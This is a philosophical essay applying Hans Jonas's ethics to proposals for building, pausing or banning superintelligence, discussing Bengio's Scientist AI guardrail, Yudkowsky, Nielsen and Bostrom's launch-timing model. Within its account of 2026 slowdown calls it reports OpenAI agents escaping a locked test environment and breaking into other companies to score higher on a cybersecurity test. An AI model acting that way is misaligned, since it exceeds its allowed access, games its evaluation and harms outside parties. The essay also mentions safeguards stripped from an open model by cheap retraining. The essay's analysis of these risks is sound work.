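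In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues went further and proposed a "Scientist AI", which would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would form theories to explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities rather than a single confident answer. Researchers could use the system to speed up science, or as a guardrail on other AI systems. The guardrail would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause serious harm and block the action if the probability exceeded a limit.

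Jonas might have recognised two of his own ideas here. A reliable forecaster with no goals of its own would be a good instrument for the "comparative futurology" he wanted. The guardrail blocks a dangerous action however large the possible benefits. This is somewhat like his rule that bad forecasts take priority over good ones. People would still have to define harm and set the limit, but that takes much less wisdom than designing a good world.

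Modest systems can still produce a large change. If every company, ministry and army came to rely on correctable superintelligent systems, each system would have an off switch, but people would depend on the systems too much to use it. This would be an example of what Jonas calls power of the second degree. A correctable system also obeys whoever is entitled to correct it, who could be a tyrant. An AI that only answers questions would speed up discovery in every field at once, which would greatly advance the Baconian programme. Bengio and his colleagues also suggest that it could help researchers learn how to build safer superintelligent agents. Modest aims therefore avoid making utopia a goal, but people would still need other means to control utopian drift.

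### How the plans compare

The table applies the four tests to what each text proposes. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably go the other way.

| Plan or vision | Total and hard to reverse? | Treats present humanity as provisional? | Needs knowledge of the ultimate good? | Promises release from necessity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: extrapolated volition | Yes | Partly | Yes, but the AI must find it | Partly |
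| Bostrom: letter from a future self | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Amodei: a century of progress in a decade | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Altman: a gradual singularity | Yes, by drift | No | Partly | Mostly |
| MacAskill: a near-best future | Yes | Partly | Yes, eventually | Not central |
| Correctable, task-limited systems | Only by drift | No | No | No |
| Bengio and colleagues: Scientist AI | Only by drift | No | No | No |

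Only Bostrom's letter clearly meets both parts of Jonas's definition. Yudkowsky and MacAskill come close. Amodei and Altman do not, because they think well of human beings as they are. That does not make their visions safer by Jonas's standards, because he feared utopias that people drift into at least as much as those they plan, and both men run companies trying to build the technology they describe.

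### The reply that the future stays open

Planners can fairly answer the charge of utopianism by saying that they do not want to fix a final state. Yudkowsky says that where humanity's course is not yet predictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. He wants to keep humankind "ultimately in charge of its own destiny". The AI would shut itself down if humanity's extrapolated volition were against having such an AI.

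Others would take time before making irreversible choices. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe and then spends a long period, perhaps centuries, working out what to aim for. MacAskill has since used the word "viatopia" for a society that is not ideal but is well placed to reach a very good future, because its risk of catastrophe is low and many possibilities remain open. This is close to Jonas's wish to preserve "the horizon of possibilities", and a critic who ignores it is attacking a plan that MacAskill and Ord do not hold.

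Openness does not answer all of Jonas's critique, since Bloch also thought the future was open and Jonas still objected that Bloch placed the human essence there. The long reflection may face the same objection. If its purpose is to find the right answer, the generations who live through it may seem to be only preparing for what comes after. But if they live full lives and argue about the good as people always have, they are not provisional in any troubling sense. Jonas thought that nobody can know in advance what free beings will become, so he would presumably have expected the reflection never to end, and would not have objected to that.

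Plans that rely on a superintelligence to secure the open future have a separate problem of scale, and Yudkowsky himself provides the best argument for this. He considers an AI that would serve each person's volition separately and rejects it as a starting point, because people could move from a collective arrangement to an individual one but not back. He calls this a "one-way hatch" and says that a starting arrangement should not include one-way steps. By his own principle, a world without a superintelligence keeps more options open, because people can build one later, but people who live under one can get rid of it only if it lets them.

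A defender could say that constitutions also bind later generations in order to keep them free. The comparison is fair up to a point, since people accept some permanent limits to keep the future open. But people apply constitutions, and other people can outvote or overthrow those who apply them. Under extrapolated volition, a protest would count as evidence about what people want, and Yudkowsky says that if people scream, the rules change. Yet he also allows the extrapolation to override what they want at the moment. People would have an open future only as long as the AI had judged their wishes correctly.

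The other defence is that a world without superintelligence will not last, because someone less careful will build it and close off every option. That may be true, but the planner is then proposing a rescue rather than a better future, and Jonas judged rescues by different rules.

A plan for an open future that only a superintelligence can secure is therefore still utopian in scale, because one generation decides for all later ones who, or what, will keep their choices open. It is utopian in Jonas's full sense only if its planners also believe that people are not yet fit to make those choices. A plan could avoid being utopian in either sense if the systems stayed correctable and elected governments and courts kept the power to limit them. Later generations could then still decide against superintelligence.

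## Does Jonas support calls to slow or stop the building of superintelligence?

Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so people can still decide not to, and since 2023 many have called for a pause, a ban or at least slower development. Henriques made the most direct attempt to defend such a call with Jonas's arguments. He finds much support in Jonas but uses only half of what Jonas said.

### From the heuristics of fear to a moratorium

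Henriques begins with an open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than thirty thousand people had signed it by mid-June. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought six months was far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium, under which governments would shut down the large clusters of chips that companies use to train AI, limit the computing power anyone may use for training, track every chip sold, and bomb data centres that broke the rules.

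Some readers called Yudkowsky a technophobe, and an essay by the philosopher Gérard Lebrun had given Jonas the same label in Brazil. Henriques rejects the label for both. He instead distinguishes critics, who want to set limits to technology, from dogmatists, who think limits are impossible and accept its endless growth.

1. People must not endanger the future of genuine human life. Henriques takes this from Jonas as an axiom, and finds it convincing because people naturally care about children. He notes that Yudkowsky wrote about the danger to his own daughter.
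2. People therefore have Jonas's two duties, to forecast the long-term effects of a new technology and to let fear of them guide what they do.
3. When forecasts conflict, the bad one takes priority. AI might destroy humanity, and the possibility is enough to justify a pause.
4. The two possible mistakes are unequal. If the critics are right and nobody pauses, everyone dies and later generations never exist. If the dogmatists are right and people pause anyway, the world loses only some technological progress and some capitalist competition.

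The third step is weaker than Yudkowsky's claim. Yudkowsky argued that everyone would most likely die, while Henriques, who says he is not competent to defend the technical case, claims only that this is possible. The weaker claim is easier to accept, but the same reasoning would have stopped the Large Hadron Collider. Henriques would do better to rely on a 2022 survey he mentions in passing, in which the median AI expert gave a 10 per cent chance that people would fail to control advanced AI and would go extinct or suffer something similarly permanent and severe.

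The fourth step leaves out much of the harm a moratorium might do. Sick people might have to wait longer for a cure, although Jonas would not have let that outweigh a danger to humanity. The bombing is a bigger problem, because in his *Time* article Yudkowsky accepted some risk of nuclear war to stop a dangerous training run. If the country being bombed has nuclear weapons, both bombing it and letting the training run continue could lead to catastrophe. Jonas held that people must never stake humanity as a whole, so his principles fit a treaty that the nuclear powers join much better than they fit air strikes.

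Henriques gives Jonas's critique of utopia only one sentence, reporting that Jonas strongly criticised every ideal that treats technological development as necessarily a source of progress. He also reports Yudkowsky's view that people could in principle build a superintelligence that cared about them, but he does not ask whether Jonas would have wanted one. Henriques himself uses "utopian" to describe the hope of restraining technology at all. He ends up defending a delay, but he doesn't consider whether Jonas gives people a reason to refuse to build superintelligence even after they can dismiss the bad forecasts.

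### Delay or renunciation?

Some people want to delay superintelligence until it is safe, while others would refuse it even then. Jonas's heuristics of fear strongly supports delay, since he thought that ignorance of the consequences was a reason for restraint and that people are freest to hold back at the first step. A case for refusing even safe superintelligence would have to rest on his critique of utopia or his idea of genuine human life.

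The strictest recent call is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it and whatever they intended. They want an international treaty to stop the work, and suggest that nobody should keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Even this treaty would in principle only delay superintelligence, because they object to the methods, not the goal. Yudkowsky has said in interviews that he would use the time to make human beings more intelligent so that they could solve alignment. Jonas's principles support the treaty, but he would probably have opposed that use of the time, because he doubted that anyone was qualified to redesign human beings.

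In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The ban they proposed is therefore conditional, though Improve the News' *Open Letter Calls for Superintelligence Development Ban* summed up the case for it as keeping a Pandora's box shut, which sounds like renunciation. In the meantime, the signatories hoped for health and prosperity from less powerful AI tools.

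This statement comes closest to Jonas's position because its signatories worried about the loss of freedom and dignity as well as extinction, and because its second condition allows the public to reject a superintelligence that experts consider safe. Jonas would still have found public support insufficient. The people most affected are not yet alive to be asked, and a contented public might approve of something that deprived its descendants of the capacity for responsibility.

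The calls of 2026 were milder, and several came from inside the industry. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that these were tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary, so the signatories were not yet asking for a delay. The letter opens with the hope that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", a line reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

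The letter followed an accident at OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said OpenAI had to pause its own training of models. He later said that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" around its new abilities. For Altman, the delay serves to prepare society for the technology, and he did not suggest that society might decide against it.

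On 4 September the New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal by the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on the safety of advanced AI. They asked the laboratories to agree among themselves on a slower pace until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for more capable systems. Eight days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally, and he committed Anthropic to the first proposal. He too was proposing a slowdown, not a refusal. He had already described what he hoped for afterwards, chiefly cures and longer lives, in *Machines of Loving Grace*.

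None of these people asked for renunciation, and most of the signatories seem to want superintelligence built eventually. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, draws on Heidegger, Arendt and the philosopher Günther Anders to argue that researchers on existential risk turn humanity's future into a technological optimisation problem. That framing leaves only the questions of how fast to develop the technology and in what order to do things, whereas Jonas also asked whether to develop it at all.

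Amodei stated the assumption most openly in a January 2026 essay, where he wrote that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Jonas's call for a power to limit technology would be pointless if the passage were inevitable. Henriques quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who argues that fatalism makes a thing inevitable, and that people then use its inevitability to justify going faster. The image of a rite of passage is also a little like Bloch's "not yet", since people go through such rites to become adults. But Amodei asked for a slower pace later that year, so he must think people can at least choose the speed.

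People sometimes renounce a line of research. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would all be mirror images of the normal ones. Immune systems might not recognise them, and they could spread unchecked and kill off many species. Scientists who had been working on parts of the problem explained the danger in the journal *Science* in 2024 and publicly gave up the work. They acted as Jonas would have wanted, stopping at an early stage because of a predicted danger. Their choice was easier than the one a company would face over superintelligence, because they were driven mainly by curiosity and had no prospect of rewards on the scale that Altman and Amodei describe.

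### When the danger is the power itself

Most people who call for a delay want it to last until superintelligence can be aligned. Nielsen, a physicist by training, argues that alignment would not remove the main danger and that work on it may bring that danger closer.

Nielsen points out that quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine but also to nuclear weapons, and that people could not have had the benefits without the danger. A superintelligence that sped up science would also speed up the discovery of weapons. He fears it might find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill all or nearly all of humanity, such as a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. He takes the idea from Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", though Bostrom's version also covers technologies that are expensive and difficult to make. Whether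 such a recipe exists depends on nature, so aligning an AI would not change it.

An aligned system would presumably refuse to give out the recipe, but Nielsen doubts that refusals can last. Armed forces will not accept a system that withholds dangerous truths, and neither will many idealists who value open inquiry. Removing the safeguards is also cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent a few hundred dollars further training an openly available model, which made it far more helpful to someone who wanted to produce a pandemic. Nielsen adds that an unrestricted system will always be easier to build than an aligned one, because understanding reality is one clear goal, whereas people disagree about what a system should refuse to do.

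Nielsen's most controversial claim is that alignment research speeds up the arrival of dangerous abilities, because it makes AI easier to sell and so draws in money. From the mid-2010s the AI researcher Paul Christiano developed a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely popular product, and that success helped to start the race between companies. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something about as bad, more likely, and says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

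He grants that a safe superintelligence would have to be aligned, but says alignment is not enough, just as safer matches alone can't protect a city from fire. He advises people to leave alignment to the companies, which have commercial reasons to pay for it, and to work on governance, defences and a pause or slowdown.

That advice is the weakest part of Nielsen's case. Companies have good reason to pay for a chatbot that doesn't insult customers. They have less reason to pay for slow research into whether a system much cleverer than its makers is hiding its aims, which is the kind of alignment that would matter most for a superintelligence. Nielsen also admits that he cannot prove that recipes for ruin exist, and that an acquaintance he respects thinks it extremely unlikely. He raises the objection that someone in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as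 much destructive power would have expected ruin, but people developed the rule of law and other institutions that prevented it. He replies that people may not have time to do this again with AI.

Nielsen and Jonas agree that a technology can be dangerous because it succeeds. "Nothing also entraps like success," Jonas said in 1972, and he thought warnings fail because "the beginnings seem mostly innocent in their smallness". Nielsen expects the same of AI, which he thinks will first bring new medicines and materials, while the people who worry about extinction keep seeming wrong.

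But Nielsen and Jonas fear different results. In Nielsen's scenario a murderous cult, an army or a rogue machine uses the new power to destroy. The harm Jonas feared can come from ordinary people using a technology for the good purposes its makers intended. If every recipe for ruin were impossible, or if people found a defence against each one, Nielsen's argument against superintelligence would lose most of its force, but Jonas could still ask what human beings would be responsible for. Nielsen also rejects making people more intelligent to keep up with AI, because cleverer people would find dangerous technologies too, whereas Jonas objected to remaking human beings at all.

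Nielsen's argument still strengthens the Jonasian case for caution, because it offers a forecast of harm that holds even if alignment succeeds and doesn't depend on Jonas's view of human nature. It could also support a permanent delay, since Nielsen writes that, depending on which recipes exist, there may be few or no environments in which a superintelligence is safe.

### Jonas on tyranny

A halt needs someone to enforce it, and Jonas's remarks on enforcement are the most troubling part of his political thought. In 1972 he doubted that elected governments would protect later generations, and added that by the time those people can complain, "we, the culprits, will no longer be there." He asked what force could represent the future in the present, but set the question aside until people knew what that force should stand for.

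He returned to it in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, assuming that humanity was heading for a universal catastrophe. Dinneen collects passages in which Jonas considered the merits of a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". Jonas thought rulers might need what Plato called a noble lie, a falsehood told for the public good, to make people enthusiastic about austerity. They might use fear "under the mask of the principle of hope". People would have to live more modestly, "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". Coronel Tarancón (2023), in *La sabiduría del temor*, adds that Jonas wanted an elite able to take responsibility for the future, and asked how it would arise and gain the power it needed.

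Critics have called this eco-authoritarianism, meaning rule by force for the sake of the environment. In *Precautionary Politics* (2006), the political theorist Kerry Whiteside argued that it follows from Jonas's premises, because if most people cannot understand the science and will not limit themselves, experts and rulers have to decide for them. Whiteside also accused Jonas of comparing real democracies with an idealised communism. The philosopher Marianna Gensabella Furnari found the noble lie self-contradictory, because it imposes a responsibility that should come from people's freedom.

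Dinneen defends Jonas by reading the passages on tyranny as examples of the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas described a frightening regime so that readers would change their habits while they were still free to choose. Jonas used Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about a contented and managed society, in the same way. Dinneen also notes that Jonas discussed the failings of actual communist states, and that he wondered whether the "grim truth" might inspire ordinary people without any lie, which he called "the better hope in dark times".

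Dinneen's defence partly succeeds, because it explains why Jonas put "freely if possible" first. But if Jonas had wanted readers to dread tyranny, he would have described what tyrants do to people, and he spent more effort on the advantages of a strong government that could impose unpopular measures. The threat also works only if he thought compulsion would be right once people had left things too late. So Dinneen makes it plausible that Jonas did not want a tyranny, but not that he would never have permitted one. Dinneen also asks whether there has ever been a well-intentioned and well-informed tyranny, and says that Jonas's idea sounds like a modest utopian hope.

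The noble lie would be especially damaging in the debate about superintelligence. Nobody can yet demonstrate the danger, so the public has to rely on what researchers say. If people learned that researchers thought it right to exaggerate for a good cause, they would have reason to ignore true warnings too.

### Would stopping superintelligence need a tyrant?

Jonas's reasons for doubting democracy apply only partly to superintelligence. He was thinking of slow damage that falls on people who cannot yet vote. He allowed that where the consequences are near enough to affect the living, "fear can do the job". Many people who warn about superintelligence think it could kill everyone now alive within years or decades, so voters have a reason of their own to stop it. The state lawmakers' September appeal is a small piece of evidence that elected politicians can respond to such a danger. It also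 suggests they have little power, since they had to ask the companies to restrain themselves.

Jonas also expected compulsion because whole populations would have to consume less. A ban on superintelligence would require much less of ordinary people, since they would be giving up something they have never had. At first it would mainly bind the companies that make advanced chips and run the largest data centres. In *The Limits of Tolerance and Responsibility*, Kolednjak reads Jonas as holding that tolerance cannot be justified when it endangers the long-term conditions of human life. A democracy can follow that principle. Democracies already forbid private citizens to make nerve gas, and they are not generally considered tyrannies for doing so.

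Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, raises another difficulty, which is that AI advances much faster than political institutions act. He compares these institutions to Treebeard, the ancient talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In four years, he says, AI models went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This is a poor argument for dictatorship, because a dictator who could act faster than a parliament could also build superintelligence faster. Rulers who want to dominate their neighbours or their own people have strong reasons to want it. The communist governments that Jonas hoped might show restraint competed with the capitalist ones over production.

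Coronel Tarancón thinks the choice between democracy and survival is a false one. He thinks governments must instead choose between limiting people now alive and letting today's political and economic elites harm everyone who comes later. Companies already make decisions for others without asking them. He concludes that governments need exceptional powers, kept in check by measures such as citizens' assemblies, rotating offices and choosing officials by lot. He writes that a catastrophe would be probable even with these powers but is guaranteed without them.

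The point about companies applies well to AI. The letter of March 2023 said that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions, so a government that steps in may be taking power from those leaders rather than from citizens. The rest of his argument applies less well, because he allows only fears that the international scientific community endorses to justify exceptional powers. Climate scientists have broadly agreed for decades that human emissions are warming the planet. Nielsen says that people are still working with toy models of superintelligence, much as physicists were when they disagreed about carbon dioxide in the early twentieth century. Without scientific agreement, nobody can say that a catastrophe is guaranteed, and a government could not yet justify asking to be trusted with exceptional powers.

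The need for coercion would also grow over time. Nielsen expects that if anyone can build an expensive superintelligence, others will eventually be able to build a cheap one. Inspectors could begin with a few dozen data centres, which a free society could probably tolerate, but they might later have to watch laboratories, universities and private homes for as long as anyone knew how to build a superintelligence. Surveillance on that scale would threaten the freedom that Jonas counted as part of genuine human life, and the officials who ran it would have the best opportunity to build a superintelligence in secret.

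## Can building aligned superintelligence be justified as an emergency measure?

Some people who want to build a superintelligence soon describe the project as a rescue. This matters because Jonas let people risk everything that others have only in order to prevent the greatest evil, and he seems never to have let them risk humanity as a whole. Builders who claim an emergency therefore have to show that humanity is already at risk, so that refusing to build would also be a gamble.

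There are two common arguments for building aligned superintelligence as an emergency measure. One is that somebody careless will build a superintelligence unless somebody careful does it sooner. The other is that an aligned superintelligence would protect humanity from war, engineered diseases and other threats. A third argument, which Bostrom (2026) works out in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is that people will die while the world waits.

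### What counts as the worst outcome?

Bostrom has a broader idea of the worst than Jonas had. In 2013 he divided existential risks into four classes, which Goff (2025) summarises.

- Human extinction: all intelligent life on Earth disappears, along with any life that might become intelligent, so no technological civilisation can arise here again.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity lasts a long time but never gets beyond technology far below the theoretical limit.
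- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is irredeemably flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

Bostrom uses "technological maturity" to mean, roughly, that people control nature and produce wealth about as well as is physically possible, which is close to what the Baconian programme would achieve if completed. Suppose people instead settle for something like present technology, use it sparingly, and live as free and responsible beings for as long as the Earth can support them. Bostrom would class this as permanent stagnation, but Jonas would see no loss in it, because it fully satisfies his imperative.

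Bostrom could reply that a civilisation with modest technology would be vulnerable to an asteroid or a war. That is a good reply, but it treats stagnation as bad only because it could lead to extinction. Someone who pleads emergency under Jonas's rule can use that version of the argument. Wealth and knowledge that people never gain are only a good forgone, so their loss would not count as an emergency. If stagnation counted as a catastrophe in itself, any permanent ban on superintelligence would be one, and anyone building superintelligence could claim to be preventing a catastrophe.

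### A careful builder must come first

The race argument starts from the plausible claim that no company or country can stop superintelligence by holding back alone. Bostrom lists ways a pause might backfire, including several in which others continue the work. Development might shift to "less scrupulous actors" or less cooperative states, governments might exempt their armed forces, and countries that signed a treaty might cheat in secret. If one of them then built a system that killed everyone, a careful builder who had stood aside would have saved nobody.

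Being first could also matter enormously. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* explains that a laboratory that starts a year behind stays roughly a year behind while progress is steady. But if AI systems began to improve themselves, the first laboratory to reach that point could pull many years ahead. It might then be able to stop the others, though that prospect also makes everyone race harder.

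A race leaves little time for care, though. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer spends its lead on extra precautions, but he adds that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a small number of months. A laboratory that is three months ahead can spend only three months on those precautions before it loses its lead. If making a superintelligence safe takes ten years, a careful builder who wins the race launches much the same machine as a careless one would have. The argument therefore works only if the builder's lead is longer than the time needed to make a superintelligence safe.

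The atomic bomb shows another difficulty, which is that a project begun as an emergency measure can continue after the emergency has passed. Many physicists joined the American project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Late in 1944 Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and he left. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States used the bombs on Japan, which was nowhere near having one.

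Jonas's example of the statesman suggests a limit to this justification, although he never applied it to such a race. A leader who takes his country into a desperate war to save it does not gain the right to conquer his neighbours. By analogy, a builder who uses the race to justify building superintelligence could claim permission only for what stops the dangerous rival. The race would not justify pursuing the cures, products and abundance for which companies also want superintelligence.

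Whether others will build superintelligence also depends partly on the people who claim that they will. Ord believes that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build it, because people now have to extrapolate to see the danger, but with gradual progress they would only have to look at what existing systems can do. The escape of OpenAI's agents, which preceded the employees' letter of July 2026, was a warning of this kind. But if AI systems start to improve themselves quickly, the warning and the danger could arrive almost together.

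### Protection from other dangers

An aligned superintelligence might also remove dangers unrelated to AI. Bostrom suggests that it could advise governments on global decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. He expects the risk of extinction from other technologies to rise, so a world that gives up superintelligence would not be safe either.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares two kinds of danger. People face state risk for as long as they remain in a situation, such as a nuclear stand-off. They face transition risk once, when they move to a new situation, such as a world with a superintelligence. If a state risk carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction every year, the cumulative chance would reach 10 per cent after about 105 years and 63 per cent after a thousand. If launching a superintelligence ended this risk for good, a one-time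 risk of 10 per cent would be the lesser danger for anyone looking more than about a century ahead. Binder was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity.

Even on this reasoning, people should delay a launch for as long as each year of safety research lowers the launch risk by more than that year's state risk. Suppose a launch today would carry a 10 per cent risk, research lowers that risk by a tenth of its value every year, and the state risk is 0.1 per cent a year. The first year of research then removes one percentage point, ten times the state risk for that year. On these invented figures, people would do best to wait about 22 years, until the launch risk had fallen just below 1 per cent.

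Binder also warns that selfish actors who value their own survival have reason to take larger risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger to humanity. A technique that cut the risk of launching from 60 to 30 per cent might persuade such an actor to launch a system he would otherwise have held back.

The protection argument fits the form of Jonas's exception better than the race argument does, because the danger threatens humanity and the builder did not cause it. But Jonas's statesman acts in his country's worst hour, and a danger of 0.1 per cent a year leaves time to try other remedies. Governments could destroy stockpiles of weapons, watch for new diseases, or use AI systems that design vaccines without being superintelligent. The argument also assumes that the danger of a launch is over once it succeeds. People would then live beside a superintelligence indefinitely,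 which has its own risks, as Bostrom's class of subsequent ruination allows. If Nielsen is right that superintelligence would speed up the discovery of weapons, it might create some of the threats it is supposed to remove.

### The lives lost to delay

The delay argument does not depend on a threat to humanity. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares launching one to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. His paper takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people now alive, and leaves the interests of future generations to later work.

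He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch everyone would have the low yearly risk of death that healthy 20-year-olds have in rich countries, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

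(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97.1 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 per cent.

Waiting may be better than either choice if research makes a launch safer in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the delay that gives the longest expected life is

t = (1/r) × ln [ p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it. The yearly chance of death is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If t is negative, launching at once is optimal under the model.

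Suppose, for example, that the risk is 10 per cent and falls by a tenth every year. Launching now gives 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 years of expected life. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 9 per cent, but about one person in forty dies in the meantime, and expected life drops to about 1,244 years, so launching now is better under the model. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, waiting a year raises expected life from 700 to about 752 years, and the best delay is 9.4 years. If it starts at 20 per cent, the best delay is eight months.

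With the same 10 per cent risk and rate of research, the calculation about humanity's survival gave a recommended wait of 22 years. The results differ because the calculations count different losses. Bostrom counts the more than a thousand expected years lost by a person who dies during the wait, but such deaths don't affect whether humanity survives.

Bostrom then adds complications, most of which change the delay without making it very long. If people value each later year 3 per cent less than the one before, they should wait longer, and should never launch if the risk is 50 per cent and research cannot reduce it. Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining life or die at once, and allowing for that reluctance also lengthens the delay somewhat. The old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the delay.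 Bostrom also distinguishes the time before anyone can build the system from a pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the real system to study, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

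When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, one reader objected that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another pointed out that besides long and pleasant lives, living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he did not claim the person-affecting view was correct, only that it might be one part of a more plausible view. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote about the paper, is one of the people whose interests it counts, but in *Full speed ahead* he finds arguments for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

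Jonas would have objected to Bostrom's starting point, that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence. In that case people die one at a time and leave others behind them, and under Jonas's imperative this difference from extinction is decisive. The difference is lost in Bostrom's comparison with surgery. A patient stakes his own life and can refuse the operation, whereas a launch would also stake the lives of people who refused and the existence of everyone who might come later. Jonas held that Achilles had every right to choose a short and glorious life for himself, but that no generation may risk being the last in order to live better. Bostrom's first calculation favours launching even at a 96 per cent risk of extinction, since expected life would still rise from 40 years to 56.

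The deaths are still real, and it would be callous to dismiss them. But Bostrom's own model suggests that looking for cures in other ways is a better response than a launch. In one scenario with an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best pause before using superintelligence grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if other medicine has already cut the death rate as far as superintelligence would. So even for people who care only about those now alive, the case for hurrying depends on having no safer way to get the same medicine.

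### When every course is dangerous

Suppose that building an aligned superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of human extinction, and that not building one carries a 15 per cent risk. Jonas's ban on staking humanity forbids both options, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. If Bertrand is right that for Jonas the mere possibility of the worst is enough to rule out an action, this deadlock would be the normal case, since every course of action could lead to extinction.

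Jonas's principles rule out counting cures or abundance in favour of building. If building carried a 10 per cent risk of the greatest evil and holding back carried 8 per cent, someone who maximises expected value might still build for the sake of the benefits, but Jonas would forbid it. If holding back carried 15 per cent instead, the most natural extension of his exception would be to choose the course that makes the greatest evil less likely, which is building. This is an inference, because he left no rule for such a case.

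The comparison should include evils other than extinction, however. Out of a hundred such worlds, humanity would survive in 90 if people built the system and in 85 if they did not. Suppose that people lost their freedom and their capacity for responsibility in ten of the 90 but in none of the 85. Genuine human life would then continue in only 80 worlds with superintelligence and in 85 without it, and the same extension of the exception would favour holding back. This example treats extinction and the survival of an unfree humanity as equally bad, but Jonas never said how to compare them.

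The answer depends even more on who or what creates the 15 per cent. If it comes from a comet that may hit the Earth, and only a superintelligence could deflect it, the builder's position is close to that of Jonas's statesman, because negotiation can't remove the threat.

Suppose instead that 3 of the 15 points come from war and disease and 12 come from other people building a careless superintelligence. Another option is then for everyone to agree not to build, which would reduce the risk to 3 per cent if the agreement held. Let q be the chance that it would hold, and suppose that the risk would return to 15 per cent if it failed. The overall risk of trying for an agreement is then 15 − 12q per cent, which is lower than the 10 per cent risk of building when q is above about 42 per cent. If a failed attempt caused no delay, so that the careful builder could still launch at 10 per cent risk,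 trying for an agreement would be better however small the chance that it held.

Suppose there are only two builders, and each thinks the other is the careless one. Each calculates that the risk is 10 per cent if it wins and 15 per cent if its rival does, so both hurry, which makes both systems less safe. Neither has to be lying about the danger, but the danger consists of the other builder acting on the same argument, so together they create the emergency that each uses as a justification. Like a statesman who has provoked a war, each may have to respond to the emergency once it exists, but cannot use it to justify having helped create it.

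Real estimates would also be much less certain than the figures in the example. The five-point gap is smaller than the disagreement between experts about the risk of AI, and builders have strong reasons to underestimate the danger of their own systems and overestimate that of their rivals' systems.

### What the plea would have to prove

The race argument can fit the exception only as a last resort. Its advocates would need evidence that a particular rival was close to building a superintelligence, that the rival's system would be much more dangerous than theirs, and that their own lead was long enough for them to make theirs safe. They would also have to show that an agreement had failed or that nobody could verify one. Inspectors and intelligence agencies could supply some of this evidence, but a general belief that the technology is inevitable does not support any of these claims. The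 small leads Bostrom describes also count against the claim that the winner would have time to be careful.

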